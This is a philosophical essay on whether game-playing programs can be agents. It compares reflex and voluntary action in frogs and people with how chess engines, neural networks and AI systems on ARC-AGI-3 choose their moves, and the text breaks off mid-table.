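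However, a survival norm doesn't separate actions from reflexes. Blinking protects the eyes and coughing clears the airway, so both serve survival as well as many actions do. Sweating and healing also help to keep a person alive, but neither is something a person does. An account based on self-maintenance therefore needs something like Burge's requirement that the behaviour come from the whole individual.

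Perhaps the survival condition defines life and not agency. A hunger striker refuses food on purpose, and a patient kept alive by a ventilator can dictate a letter. Defenders can answer that both are living bodies, and that a creature that exists by maintaining itself can acquire goals that conflict with its survival. This is plausible, but it changes what the condition explains. A person's chess moves don't help her survive any more than a program's moves help it survive. Self-maintenance might explain why she is an agent, but something else has to explain why moving the bishop is one of her actions and digesting her lunch isn't.

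### Goals from outside

Some writers deny that programs are agents because the programs' goals or behaviour come from elsewhere. An essay on the website Counterbalance denies agency to Deep Blue, arguing that digital systems are fully deterministic and so we can always trace their behaviour to the programmer, the environment or both. But if determinism is true, one could also trace a person's behaviour to her genes, upbringing and surroundings. Even Steward requires only that the agent be the source of the movement, not of the values behind it. She thinks no one could form principles and values free of all social influence.

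Formosa and colleagues compare AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, since in both cases others have imposed the values. The comparison helps explain why such systems might lack *autonomy*, which on their account requires an agent to reflect on its values and be able to revise them. But it doesn't show that the systems can't act. A woman raised to believe she must always obey her husband still acts when she cooks his dinner, even though she may not be fully autonomous in doing so.

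van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, take over Steward's idea that an agent is something that things can be *up to*, without requiring it to be alive or conscious. It is up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, they say, but not whether it sheds hair. In their model, three factors influence what an agent does:

- its accessible history, meaning what it has learned and achieved as an individual;
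- its adaptive repertoire, or the ways in which it can interact with its surroundings;
- its external environment.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think single-celled organisms regulate themselves but don't act authentically, because their responses seem to depend on what kind of organism they are and not on what each has learned. Formosa and colleagues treat a bacterium as the basic case of agency, so the two papers disagree about whether being alive is enough for agency.

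Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also deny that the language models of their time were agents. They suggest that combining Park and colleagues' architecture for simulated agents with modules like those of Coscientist, a system for chemistry research, might produce an artificial agent. A machine might even meet the stricter survival condition. A robot that had to find its own energy and replace its worn parts, and that broke down for good if it failed to do so, would have much of what the bacterium has. Formosa and colleagues likewise leave open the possibility that an artificial system could have basic agency without consciousness.

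### Options that nobody listed

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman (2022) argue that organisms discover new possibilities for action, while a program selects from a space of options that someone fixed in advance. Jaeger has defended the same contrast in later papers. A board game is the clearest case of a fixed space of options. A program playing noughts and crosses can only choose among the nine squares, whereas a child who is losing can draw a tenth or propose a different game. On this view, having thirty moves available doesn't make a chess program an agent, because it can't come up with a move that nobody gave it.

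The argument identifies a real difference between the child and the program, but it doesn't show that selecting from a fixed set is not acting. A grandmaster who considers only the legal moves is choosing from the same thirty options, and she is acting. A defender would have to say that she has a general ability to find new possibilities, even when she doesn't use it. That is a reasonable requirement for some richer kind of agency, but it is less clear why a creature without that ability couldn't act at all. The cat, for example, may catch mice in much the same ways all its life.

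Whether a set of options is fixed also depends on how one describes it. A person has a limited set of muscles, and every bodily action is some pattern of contractions, but someone who opens a lock with a hairpin for the first time has discovered a new thing to do. A program that writes messages of 100 characters, using 26 letters and a space, can produce 27¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 10¹⁴³. The set is fixed, but some of the messages would describe inventions that no one has thought of. Similarly, on a smaller scale, the rules of chess determine how a knight moves, but a player has to discover that a knight can attack a king and queen at once. Some programs have learned games without being given the rules, so engineers don't always supply even the list of legal moves.

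Roli and his co-authors could reply that these discoveries are about what listed outputs are good for, and the outputs remain the same. But that is also true of the hairpin and the muscles. A better test is whether a system can find new uses for what it can do, and come to pursue them. Laboratories that run their own experiments are a harder case than board games. Van Lier's *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* describes laboratories in which an AI system generates hypotheses and a robotic platform tests them. Their range is much wider than a chess program's, but the robot's arm can make only certain movements, and the experimental design process is often predetermined. Van Lier leaves open whether such a laboratory is autonomous or just automated at a higher level.

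A poor range of options can deprive someone of autonomy without making action impossible. Formosa and colleagues cite the philosopher Joseph Raz, who imagines a man stuck in a pit whose only choice is whether to drink a drop of water now or later. The man still acts when he drinks the water, though Raz argues that he isn't autonomous because he has no adequate range of worthwhile alternatives.

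## Where reflex ends and voluntary action begins in animals and people

Nineteenth-century physiologists disagreed for decades about whether a frog without a brain acts when it gets acid off its skin, even though it has more ways to do this than the man in the pit has to drink his water. The argument that many reflexes never add up to a voluntary action depends on a real difference between the two. If reflexes shade into voluntary actions, or if "voluntary" covers several unrelated features, it is harder to say what combining reflexes could or couldn't produce.

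### The decapitated frog

In 1853 the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger published experiments on decapitated frogs. *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (Klein, 2016) describes the procedure that later textbooks taught. The experimenter destroys a frog's brain but leaves its spinal cord, hangs the frog from a hook and touches its thigh with paper dipped in acetic acid. The frog wipes the acid away with one foot. The experimenter rinses the frog, waits five minutes, cuts off the foot it used and applies the acid again. This time the frog typically wipes with its other foot or rubs its thigh against a nearby surface.

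The first wipe could be a simple reflex, but the second is harder to explain because the frog pursues the same result by different means. Pflüger concluded that the spinal cord produces its own consciousness. The philosopher Rudolf Lotze replied that the frog's nervous system had learned these responses before the operation, so the cord was only repeating them, rather as a program reads answers from a lookup table that someone else filled in.

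In *Has a Frog a Soul* (1870), the English biologist T. H. Huxley described a result that counts against Lotze. If the experimenter holds the acid-irritated leg out at a right angle to the body, the other leg slowly rises to a matching position and rubs the acid off. Few frogs are likely to have practised this movement, and Huxley wrote that the spinal cord could respond to "an entirely new case".

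Huxley still didn't think the cord chooses. He pointed out that a man with a badly injured spinal cord draws up his leg when someone irritates the foot, although he feels nothing and can't move the leg himself. He also imagined sending a frog's head and trunk a hundred miles in opposite directions. Each would go on adapting means to ends. If only one had a soul, matter could behave purposively without a soul. If both did, the soul would have to be divisible or operate across two hundred miles, and Huxley couldn't see how such a soul would differ from matter.

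Pflüger's main ally in Britain, George Henry Lewes, treated the choice of means to an end as the mark of volition. He thought a frog without a brain would show any outward sign of volition his opponents proposed, so they would have to ascribe a will to that frog or deny one to healthy animals. By 1874 Huxley was willing to accept something close to the second option. He compared consciousness to the whistle on a steam engine, which accompanies the engine's work without affecting it.

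William James described the mechanists' proposal that the spinal cord is "a machine with few reflexes" and the brain's hemispheres are a machine with many, "and that that is all the difference". This is very close to the second step of the argument about game-playing systems, applied to people. James also saw that one could reason in the other direction, as Pflüger and Lewes did, and say that if the brain chooses and the cord differs from it only in degree, perhaps the cord chooses too.

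Klein argues that no experiment settled the dispute, and that physiologists came to agree with Huxley because research seeking mechanical explanations was so productive. By 1911 a Harvard textbook included the claim, with little argument, that purposive movements needn't be intended. Klein's conclusion concerns consciousness, but how the spinal cord produces one movement rather than another is a separate question that experiments can help answer.

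### How the cord settles on a movement

Pflüger's frog might have changed feet simply because a reflex spreads to other parts of the body when irritation continues. When Lewes touched the eye of a frog that still had the lowest part of its brain, the eyelid closed. If he repeated the touch three or four times, the frog raised a foreleg to push the irritant away, and if he continued, it turned its head. *On Reflex Motions*, an old medical report, similarly found that how far a reflex movement spreads depends mainly on the strength of the stimulus and how irritable the animal is. A frog missing a foot can't remove the acid, so the irritation continues and may make the other leg move without any part of the cord having to compare the two legs.

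This rule doesn't explain how the second leg finds a foot in an unusual position. To do that, the spinal cord must combine information about where the irritation is and how the legs are placed. Modern experiments suggest how it builds the movement. Electrical stimulation at particular points in a frog's spinal cord produces characteristic patterns of force in the leg. According to *Spinal primitives and intra-spinal micro-stimulation (ISMS) based prostheses*, these patterns usually add together when combined, but in 15–20% of trials one pattern dominates. The review reports that Kargo and Giszter found the same rules at work in natural wiping. *Muscle synergies in neuroscience and robotics* notes that the rules also account for the rapid corrections frogs make during a wipe.

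A few such building blocks can produce many movements. Suppose a cord had six and could use each at four strengths, including zero. It would have 4⁶ = 4,096 possible combinations, more than the number of entries in the noughts-and-crosses table. Unlike the table, the cord wouldn't need to store each combination separately.

A single type of stimulus can also lead to different kinds of response. *A Stochastic Dynamic Operator Framework That Improves the Precision of Analysis* describes a frog preparation in which the same type of electrical stimulus to the heel made the frog either wipe with both legs or pull the stimulated leg away. The researchers adjusted the electrodes until they got wiping, so small differences in the stimulus may have determined the response. Even so, this variation poses a difficulty for Wu's claim that the input to a reflex is not available for multiple responses.

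The frog gives the argument some support. Its spinal cord has several responses available and produces one of them, but there is no evidence that it models the alternatives and compares their results. If we hesitate to call the wiping voluntary, a lack of options isn't the reason. However, the frog also shows that "reflex" can cover much more than a single fixed link between stimulus and response. It changes how it wipes to suit its situation, which the noughts-and-crosses table can't do for any situation its programmer didn't list.

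### Reflexes that follow instructions

In healthy people, a decision can change how a reflex works. In 1956 the physiologist P. H. Hammond published a report on how a prior instruction affects an apparently involuntary muscle response. In later experiments of this kind, the experimenter first tells a person either to resist a pull on her arm or to let go. She then holds her elbow at a fixed angle against a steady force, and a machine gives her arm a sudden extra pull.

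Stretching the muscle produces a series of responses, and the timings below are approximate:

| Time after the pull | Response | Effect of the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 25–50 milliseconds | Short-latency response, through the spinal cord | Modest in most studies, absent in some |
| 50–100 milliseconds | Long-latency response, through the cord and the brain | Much larger |
| After about 100 milliseconds | Deliberate reaction | The person resists or lets go |

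The long-latency response comes too soon to be an ordinary deliberate reaction, yet it is usually stronger when the person means to resist. Researchers have identified the primary motor cortex, a part of the brain that helps control voluntary movement, as one of its main sources. They disagree about how much other regions contribute.

The pull triggers this response, but the person's earlier decision to resist helps set its size, so it is not a pure reflex. By the time the response begins, it is too late for her to change her mind. Gerald Loeb, one of Prochazka's co-authors, would still call it a reflex, because he defines a reflex as a triggered response that a person can't voluntarily modify *while it is happening*, even if she can alter it in advance.

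Researchers have known since the nineteenth century that even the knee jerk varies in size with what the person is preparing to do. A similar reflex, triggered electrically, shrinks when people walk and shrinks further when they run, and training with rewards can change its size over time. In stick insects, the same signal from a leg joint makes the muscles resist a movement when the insect is at rest and assist it when the insect is active. It isn't clear that any animal has the kind of reflex the argument starts from, in which a stimulus always produces the same response.

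People can also prepare a set of links between stimuli and responses. John Rothwell, another of the physiologists at the 1998 workshop, describes experiments by McCloskey and colleagues in which people responded correctly to stimuli they didn't consciously perceive, even when they had to choose between responses. They could do this only if they had already learned what to do when they did perceive the stimuli. Once prepared, they worked much like a table, with one response for each stimulus. But they had agreed to their instructions and could have accepted different ones. The noughts-and-crosses table can't replace its own entries, however many it has.

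### When the usual signs disagree

Injury and illness can separate features that usually occur together in voluntary action. After some strokes, a person's hand may reach out and grasp nearby objects without her meaning it to, a condition called alien limb syndrome. Rothwell reports that patients may sit on the hand to keep it still. The grasping is complex and looks purposeful, and the patient is fully conscious of it, but she can't control it.

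The tics of Tourette's syndrome, which can be sudden jerks of a limb or outbursts of speech, don't seem to serve any goal. Yet people can hold them back for a while by an effort of will, until the urge becomes too strong. If being able to suppress a movement made it voluntary, a tic would be more voluntary than an alien hand's skilful grasp.

Most ordinary behaviour is not under close conscious control. Someone driving home may be so absorbed in a work problem that she can't remember her route. Rothwell proposes that a movement is voluntary to the extent that we can influence it, whether or not we are attending to it. This definition rightly classes the drive as something she does. Rothwell admits that it gives an outside observer no way to recognise such influence, and he suspects that we may have to rely on what people report.

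### A chess master with no time to think

Chess gives a more demanding example of skilled behaviour without much attention. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart describe an informal test of the international master Julio Kaplan in their book *Mind over Machine* (1986). Kaplan played at about five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. He still held his own over a series of games. The Dreyfuses concluded that an expert can see what to do without analysing the position or making a plan.

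Nobody would say that Kaplan's moves merely happened to him, so the test is good evidence that someone can act without deliberating at length. Even if his training had linked each kind of position directly to a suitable move, making him more like a policy than like Aristotle's doctor, he would still be playing chess. Going straight from a position to a move is therefore not enough by itself to rule out a program as an agent.

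The test doesn't show that Kaplan had no represented options. Five seconds is at least fifty times as long as a long-latency stretch response takes to begin, which leaves time to compare two or three moves quickly. Adding numbers takes up attention and verbal memory, but it may interfere less with picturing a board. A comparison might also happen without the player noticing, as McDermott suggested about moves that "just occur" to grandmasters. The test also involved only one player and didn't measure how much better he would have played without the sums.

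Kaplan could also have stopped adding, taken longer over a difficult position or refused to continue, even if he did none of these on a given move. On Rothwell's account, these abilities help make even his fastest moves voluntary.

### Trying not to be predictable

Some psychologists treat freedom from one's own routines as a mark of voluntary action. According to *The psychology of volition*, the main difference between a voluntary act and a reflex, for an outside observer, is that nobody can fully predict the voluntary act from what came before it. Experimenters have therefore often told people to press whichever key they like, though people may still follow a pattern when they do so.

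Ota, Charles and Haggard (2023), in *Autonomous behaviour and the limits of human volition*, tested whether people can break such patterns when it pays to do so. In their game, 152 participants pressed a key to deliver food while trying to avoid virtual birds that would intercept it. The birds learned from each person's earlier timing. After a baseline stage that punished immediate responses, different birds exploited different habits:

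| Block | Pattern the birds punished | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Responding immediately | 96.6% |
| 1 | Favouring one time, such as always pressing early | 64.3% |
| 2 | Following a sequence, such as early, late, early, late | 59.0% |
| 3 | Reacting to the last result by repeating a success or changing after a failure | 56.9% |

The success rates come from Kara-Yakoubian (2024), *New study examines the dynamics of adaptive autonomy in human volition*. Nobody told the participants how the birds worked. Ota and colleagues concluded that people could free themselves from favourite timings and sequences, but not from the influence of their last result. The success rates alone don't establish this, since the second and third blocks differ by only about two percentage points. Everyone also met the birds in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

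A simplified game shows why the third habit is costly. Suppose there are only three moments at which to press, and the bird has to guess which one the player will use. A player who chooses at random escapes two times in three, whatever the bird does. Now suppose she repeats her choice after an escape and switches to one of the other two moments after being caught. A bird that knows this catches her after every escape and half the time after every capture. If *w* is the proportion of rounds in which she escapes, then in the long run

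*w* = ½(1 − *w*)

so *w* = 1/3. The habit halves her success.

Other experiments give mixed results on how hard this habit is to break. *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure* found that competition made people switch more often but also gave them a strong tendency to repeat successful choices and abandon unsuccessful ones. In *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, participants as a group played simple games almost randomly and showed no such overall bias. The limit that Ota and colleagues found may therefore depend on the game.

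None of these experiments shows that unpredictability makes an act voluntary. A random number generator would do very well against the birds without trying to do anything, and a participant who always presses early still acts each time. The finding that people can change their policy when it starts to fail is more relevant. In a talk abstract with the same title as the paper, Ota and Haggard report that changing policy didn't seem to require awareness of what the birds were punishing. People apparently learned what their opponent was likely to do and adjusted, which a program could also do if it modeled its opponent.

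### The feeling of having a choice

The number of options does affect how people experience their actions. In *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency*, Barlas and Obhi (2013) had participants press a button when one, three or seven were available. Each press produced a tone. Participants watched a clock and reported when they had pressed the button or heard the tone. These reports measure intentional binding, or how close in time an act and its effect seem, which Lynn and colleagues also studied. Binding was strongest with seven buttons, weaker with three and weakest with one.

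Psychologists often use intentional binding to measure the *sense of agency*, the experience of controlling one's actions and their effects. Later work also links the sense of agency to freedom of choice. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (Kong, 2026) cites an experiment by Caspar and colleagues in which coercion reduced intentional binding even though people carried out the movements normally.

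A participant with a single button still pressed it voluntarily and could have refused, so the experiment doesn't show that seven buttons give someone more agency than one. It varied the number of options but left the capacity to act in place, which if anything suggests that the two are separate. Kong distinguishes the experience of making a decision from the experience of moving and of producing an effect. Extra buttons might strengthen the experience of deciding without making the press any more of an action.

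The measure is also open to doubt. According to Kong, binding may partly reflect whether people see one event as causing another, or can predict it, rather than whether they acted intentionally. Binding also often fails to match how much control people report feeling. Even a perfect measure would only measure a feeling. The driver who can't remember her route may have felt very little control even though she was driving. If a chess program has no feelings, it lacks a sense of agency, but that doesn't settle whether it has agency.

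### A line, a scale or several distinctions

The evidence doesn't support a single sharp line. The common signs of voluntary action occur in too many combinations:

| Behaviour | Starts without an outside trigger | Suits its means to a result | The person or animal can hold it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee jerk | No | To some extent | Barely |
| Wiping by a frog without a brain | No | Yes | No sign of this |
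| Long-latency response to a pull | No | Yes, as instructed | Only by preparing beforehand |
| Alien hand's grasp | Unclear | Apparently | No |
| Tic in Tourette's syndrome | Usually | No | For a while |
| Kaplan's rapid chess move | No | Yes | Yes |

A clear line between reflex and voluntary action would have established the argument's first step, that a knee jerk is not a voluntary action. But to show which side of the line a chess program is on, a defender of the argument would also need to know which feature distinguishes voluntary action from reflex and whether the program has it.

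The neurologist John Hughlings Jackson instead proposed a scale from the most automatic movements to the least. The physiologists at the workshop who judged movements by their complexity held a similar view. If they are right, a reflex system becomes capable of voluntary action when links are added and connected, so the argument's second step is false. A defender could say that programs are still too near the automatic end, but that would be a difference of degree rather than kind. The scale also has trouble accounting for the alien hand, whose movements are involuntary yet more complex than many voluntary ones.

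Several separate distinctions between reflex and voluntary action fit the evidence best, and most of them are matters of degree. Patrick Haggard's seminar abstract *Beyond volition* makes a similar division, treating volition as a combination of generating actions, being flexible and pursuing goals through complex problem-solving. If he is right, some of these can be present without the others.

This also weakens Lewes's dilemma. The frog without a brain suits its means to its ends, but we don't have to ascribe a will to it, because it may lack other things an intact frog has. Huxley observed that a frog without its cerebral hemispheres can still swim and jump but never does so spontaneously. Lewes eventually gave up spontaneity as a sign of volition, partly because he thought apparently spontaneous acts have internal stimuli. Even if he was right about that, a frog that looks for food differs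 from one that must have food put in its throat.

If reflex and voluntary action differ in several ways, the argument has to name the difference it relies on. It can't be the ability to start without a prompt, since Kaplan also waited for his opponent's moves. The claim that programs don't suit their moves to a goal is stronger against the table than against a program that searches. The best candidate is the ability to hold back or revise a response for reasons of one's own, which Kaplan had and a larger table would still lack. But a table lacks that ability because of how it works, and the frog suggests that even a biological system can have a wide choice of movements without it.

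## What happens inside programs that play games

The argument about game-playing systems also holds only if such a system is a large set of links, each from a position to a move. The noughts-and-crosses table fits this description. Chess programs are harder to judge, because some search thousands of possible continuations, some pass the position through a neural network once, and some do both.

### How a search engine picks a move

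Stockfish is a chess engine that uses traditional search. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes Stockfish 17, the strongest engine at the time, as relying on alpha-beta search and on evaluation functions that programmers wrote by hand and later improved with a neural network.

The engine lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on. It scores the positions at the end of these lines and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. If every position has 30 legal moves, there are 30⁴ = 810,000 lines four moves long, so the engine has to save work wherever it can.

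Alpha-beta pruning saves work by dropping a move as soon as one reply refutes it. Suppose the engine has calculated that a knight move will leave it at least a pawn ahead. It then examines a queen move and finds that the first reply wins the queen. The opponent needs only one good reply, so the engine rejects the queen move without examining the others. If it always examined the best moves first, it would need to score only 1,799 of the 810,000 final positions.

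Stockfish rejects the queen move because of where it leads, and nothing in this process stores a reply to the position on the board. Like the noughts-and-crosses search program, it is therefore "a set of links" only in the weak sense that it has a policy. List would still say that "play the highest-scoring move" explains all this without a chooser. When very few pieces are left, an engine can also stop comparing moves and consult a table instead.

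### How AlphaZero and Leela pick a move

AlphaZero and its open-source successor, Leela Chess Zero, combine a neural network with a different kind of search. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that Leela's network has two outputs. The policy output gives each legal move a probability, which the search uses to decide which moves to explore. The value output predicts the result of the game from a given position, and the search uses this prediction to judge the positions it reaches.

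In the usual version of this search, the program explores whichever move has the highest value of

*Q* + *cP*√*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the average predicted result of the positions the search has reached through that move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. *P* is the probability the network assigns to the move, *n* is the number of times the search has tried the move, *N* is the total for all moves, and *c* is a constant, which we can set to 1.

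Suppose the search has made 100 tries. It has tried a quiet move, with *P* = 0.6, 80 times, and its average result is 0.1. It has tried a sacrifice, with *P* = 0.1, only four times, but the average result is 0.3. The quiet move scores 0.1 + 0.6 × 10/81 ≈ 0.17 and the sacrifice scores 0.3 + 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.5, so the search tries the sacrifice next. If the sacrifice keeps doing well, the search will try it more and more. The engine then plays the move it has tried most often, which may not be the one its network first rated highest.

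Leela's training games come from self-play, in which the engine plays both sides. The policy output is trained to match how the search divided its tries among the moves, and the value output is trained to predict who won. The network's output for a position therefore comes to reflect some of what searches find, even before a new search begins.

Search makes these programs much stronger than their networks are alone. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament between engines with and without search. Leela's policy network had an Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, of 2292 when it played its most probable move. The full engine, with 400 tries per move, had a rating of 2858, which means it would score about 96% against its own network. AlphaZero's rating rose from 1777 to 2470 with search.

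### Strong chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues also tested how well a network could play without search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single computer about 8,864 days. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict the estimates. The largest had 270 million parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

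In fast games against people, this network reached a Lichess rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Its rating against other programs was only 2299, perhaps because programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely and don't resign when losing.

"Without search" doesn't mean without comparing moves. The researchers tried three designs, which they compared using a smaller network:

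| What the network predicts | How the program picks a move | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| How good each legal move is | Rates every legal move and plays the best | 83.3% |
| How good a position is | Rates the position after each legal move and plays the one that is worst for the opponent | 77.5% |
| Which move Stockfish would play | Plays the most probable move | 65.7% |

Much of the difference arises because the first design was trained on far more data. The first design rates about thirty moves without working out where they lead. The second looks one move ahead, because the program works out the position after each move and the network then rates it. The third comes closest to a direct link from position to move, although even its network gives a probability to each possible move.

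Because the network plays without search and receives only the current position, with no record of its earlier moves, it can let a won game end in a draw. When it is winning easily, it may rate several moves as certain wins and switch between different ways of winning. In one game it passed over a checkmate in three moves for one in five, with nothing to ensure that it would continue with the slower plan. To prevent such draws, the researchers had Stockfish pick the move whenever the network rated its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed. The network has nothing that persists from move to move in the way a player's intention to finish the game a certain way does.

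### Why a single pass need not be a lookup

A searchless network maps each position to an output in a single pass, but it can't do this by looking up stored answers in a table. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, and almost every new game soon reaches positions that weren't. The network also couldn't have stored the training answers one by one. Each answer was one of 128 levels, which takes 7 bits, so a plain list of them all would need about 107 billion bits. At 32 bits per parameter, the network has fewer than 9 billion bits.

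A network that doesn't look up its moves in a table might instead apply thousands of rules of thumb to the current position, such as one that favours attacking two pieces at once. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network that finds the only drawing move in a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. But a network could recognise a fortress by its shape without working out any future moves.

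A network could also look ahead within a single pass. In the noughts-and-crosses position with three empty squares, the search program worked through five ways the game could continue. An engineer could build that search as a circuit with several layers. The first layer would form the three boards that crosses could produce, the next would form the boards after each reply, and later layers would compare the results and output a move. Signals would pass through each layer only once, but the circuit would compare the same moves as the program.

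So "a single pass" describes only the route that signals take through the network. The number of layers limits how many steps the network can perform in sequence, whereas a program that searches through moves can keep calculating until its time runs out. Researchers have started to find out whether trained networks perform anything like these steps by examining their internal workings.

### Looking ahead inside Leela's network

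In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela's policy network with the search switched off. The network has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate set of internal numbers, or activations, for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it computes about a particular square.

In one chess puzzle, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If a chess-playing network picks the knight move by looking ahead, its activations for h4 should matter to its choice, even though no piece goes there this turn. If it relies on how the current position looks, h4 should matter no more than most other squares.

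To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a slightly altered version of each puzzle, in which a different move was best. They ran the network on both versions, copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run, and measured how much less likely the network was to pick the right move. Replacing the activations for the square of the player's move after next, such as h4, typically had a large effect. In the tenth layer, it lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the 61 squares with no special role lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

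The researchers also found a component that often passes information from the square of the later move to the square of the immediate one. Of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, they set to zero only the one that controls this transfer. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Finally, they trained a simple classifier to read the later move from the activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a classifier trained on a network with random parameters.

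These findings are good evidence that the network represents a future move in Yetman's sense, since it carries information about that move and uses it to pick the current one. But the researchers deliberately chose puzzles that favour look-ahead. From a set of 900,000, they kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker version didn't. The network may rely on rules of thumb in most ordinary positions, as human players often do. The study also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so it couldn't show whether the network compares several.

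Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied a chess network on 609 puzzles in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Disturbing the activations for a later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line. We would expect this if the network weighs the two moves partly by what they lead to. Using a classifier, Cruz also found traces of moves as far as the seventh in a line, counting both players' moves, though accuracy for the seventh was low.

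Cruz couldn't tell whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. That uncertainty matters less for the argument about reflexes than it might seem, because a pattern-matcher that works on representations of future moves is already more than a set of links from the current position to a move.

Researchers have reported such results outside chess too. Sandmann and colleagues cite Bush and co-authors' *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning* (2025) for evidence of planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. "Model-free" means that nobody built a model of the game into the system for it to plan with, so any planning must have emerged in training. Sandmann and colleagues also cite a study by Nikankin and co-authors (2025), which found that networks can do arithmetic with a collection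 of rules of thumb instead of a general method. Good performance at a task that seems to require calculation therefore doesn't show that a network calculates.

### When the look-ahead doesn't decide the move

Sandmann and colleagues confirmed Jenner's results but found that the network doesn't always play the move its look-ahead supports. They worked out which move the network would make if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which the right move ranked first at an intermediate layer but later layers replaced it with a wrong one.

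The look-ahead seemed to work normally in the forgotten puzzles. The researchers repeated Jenner's tests and got similar results, with somewhat smaller effects. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and the network played a quiet move instead in 68.3%. The researchers suspected that training had given the network a general preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. When they adjusted the activations to reduce the weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong.

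This result complicates McCarthy's account, in which an agent computes the results of its actions and then does the one whose result it prefers. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output was higher after the right move than after the move it picked. If that output counts as its preference, the network didn't follow its preference in those puzzles. To count the network as choosing in McCarthy's sense, one would have to show that look-ahead determines its move, not just that look-ahead occurs.

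This doesn't show that the network's moves are reflexes. A cautious chess player still acts when she sees that a queen sacrifice wins but distrusts her calculation and plays something safe. So does Wu's driver when he drives home out of habit although he meant to buy milk. The full Leela engine recovers the lost solutions if it has enough time to search, so the network and the engine can differ in whether look-ahead determines the move.

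How the network learned matters in other accounts of agency. Jenner and colleagues report that the version they studied learned by imitating the results of an earlier version's searches. Butlin counts a system as an agent only if it learned from the effects of its own outputs, so he would have reason to exclude this network and Ruoss's transformer, which imitates Stockfish. He could still count a network with the same abilities as an agent if it had learned by playing.

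### Games with undisclosed rules

Chess programs usually get their rules from engineers or learn them over many training games. A system that starts a new game without knowing the rules or the goal has to play to find out what its actions do and what counts as success. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests reasoning in AI systems, built *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) from games of this kind, all of which people can solve.

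A programmer who doesn't know which game is coming can't fill in a lookup table for it. Nor can a search engine start searching until it has some model of what its moves do. The test therefore resembles the animal experiments on consequences more than it resembles a chess tournament, although the system has to discover an unknown goal and not just adjust to a changed one. (The designers still decide which inputs each game accepts, so Roli and his co-authors could repeat their objection about fixed options.)

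The best score by a leading model when the test came out was 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper. In July 2026 the foundation reported 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), it gave two scores for a single model:

| Harness | What it is | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The same set-up for models from every company | 62.7% |
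| Provider Adapter | A set-up with context-management features that OpenAI designed | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. It passes the game's state to the model, sends the model's chosen action back, and manages the record of what has happened. ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the one to use when comparing models. Both scores date from the same day, so the difference between them reflects the set-up, not an improvement in the model.

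That difference makes it harder to say whether the agent, if there is one, is the model alone or the model together with its harness. Similarly, a man with severe memory loss might be able to finish a long task only with the help of a notebook. We would say that he acts and the notebook doesn't, because we already know that he is an agent. We don't know whether a language model is one, and the part that keeps the record may be as important to adapting as the part that picks the moves.

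High scores on these games are good evidence that a system can adjust its actions based on the results of earlier ones. They don't show how it does this or whether it wants to win. ARC Prize itself doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence.

The results do affect Wong's assessment of ChatGPT. He noted that it did well in conversation. In one set of experiments, people judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people. But he thought researchers remained sceptical partly because ChatGPT did poorly on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), an earlier set of visual puzzles, and on similar tests. He argued that general abilities in people and other animals depend on more specific ones, so we have less reason to attribute real agency to a system that converses well but fails at basic abstraction.

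Wong wrote this in 2025 and extended it to other language models, including Claude. The evidence is now out of date. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports a score of 97.5% on the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, so anyone who doubts that current models are agents needs other grounds. Wong also argues that researchers don't understand how the architecture of these models produces their abilities, and high test scores don't remove that objection. The work on Leela shows how much effort it takes to answer that kind of question, even for a network that only plays chess.

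### A hierarchy of information processing

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, propose a test that depends on mechanism and not on performance. They sort systems into three classes by how they turn an input *I* into an output *R*:

| Class | What the system does | Formula | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
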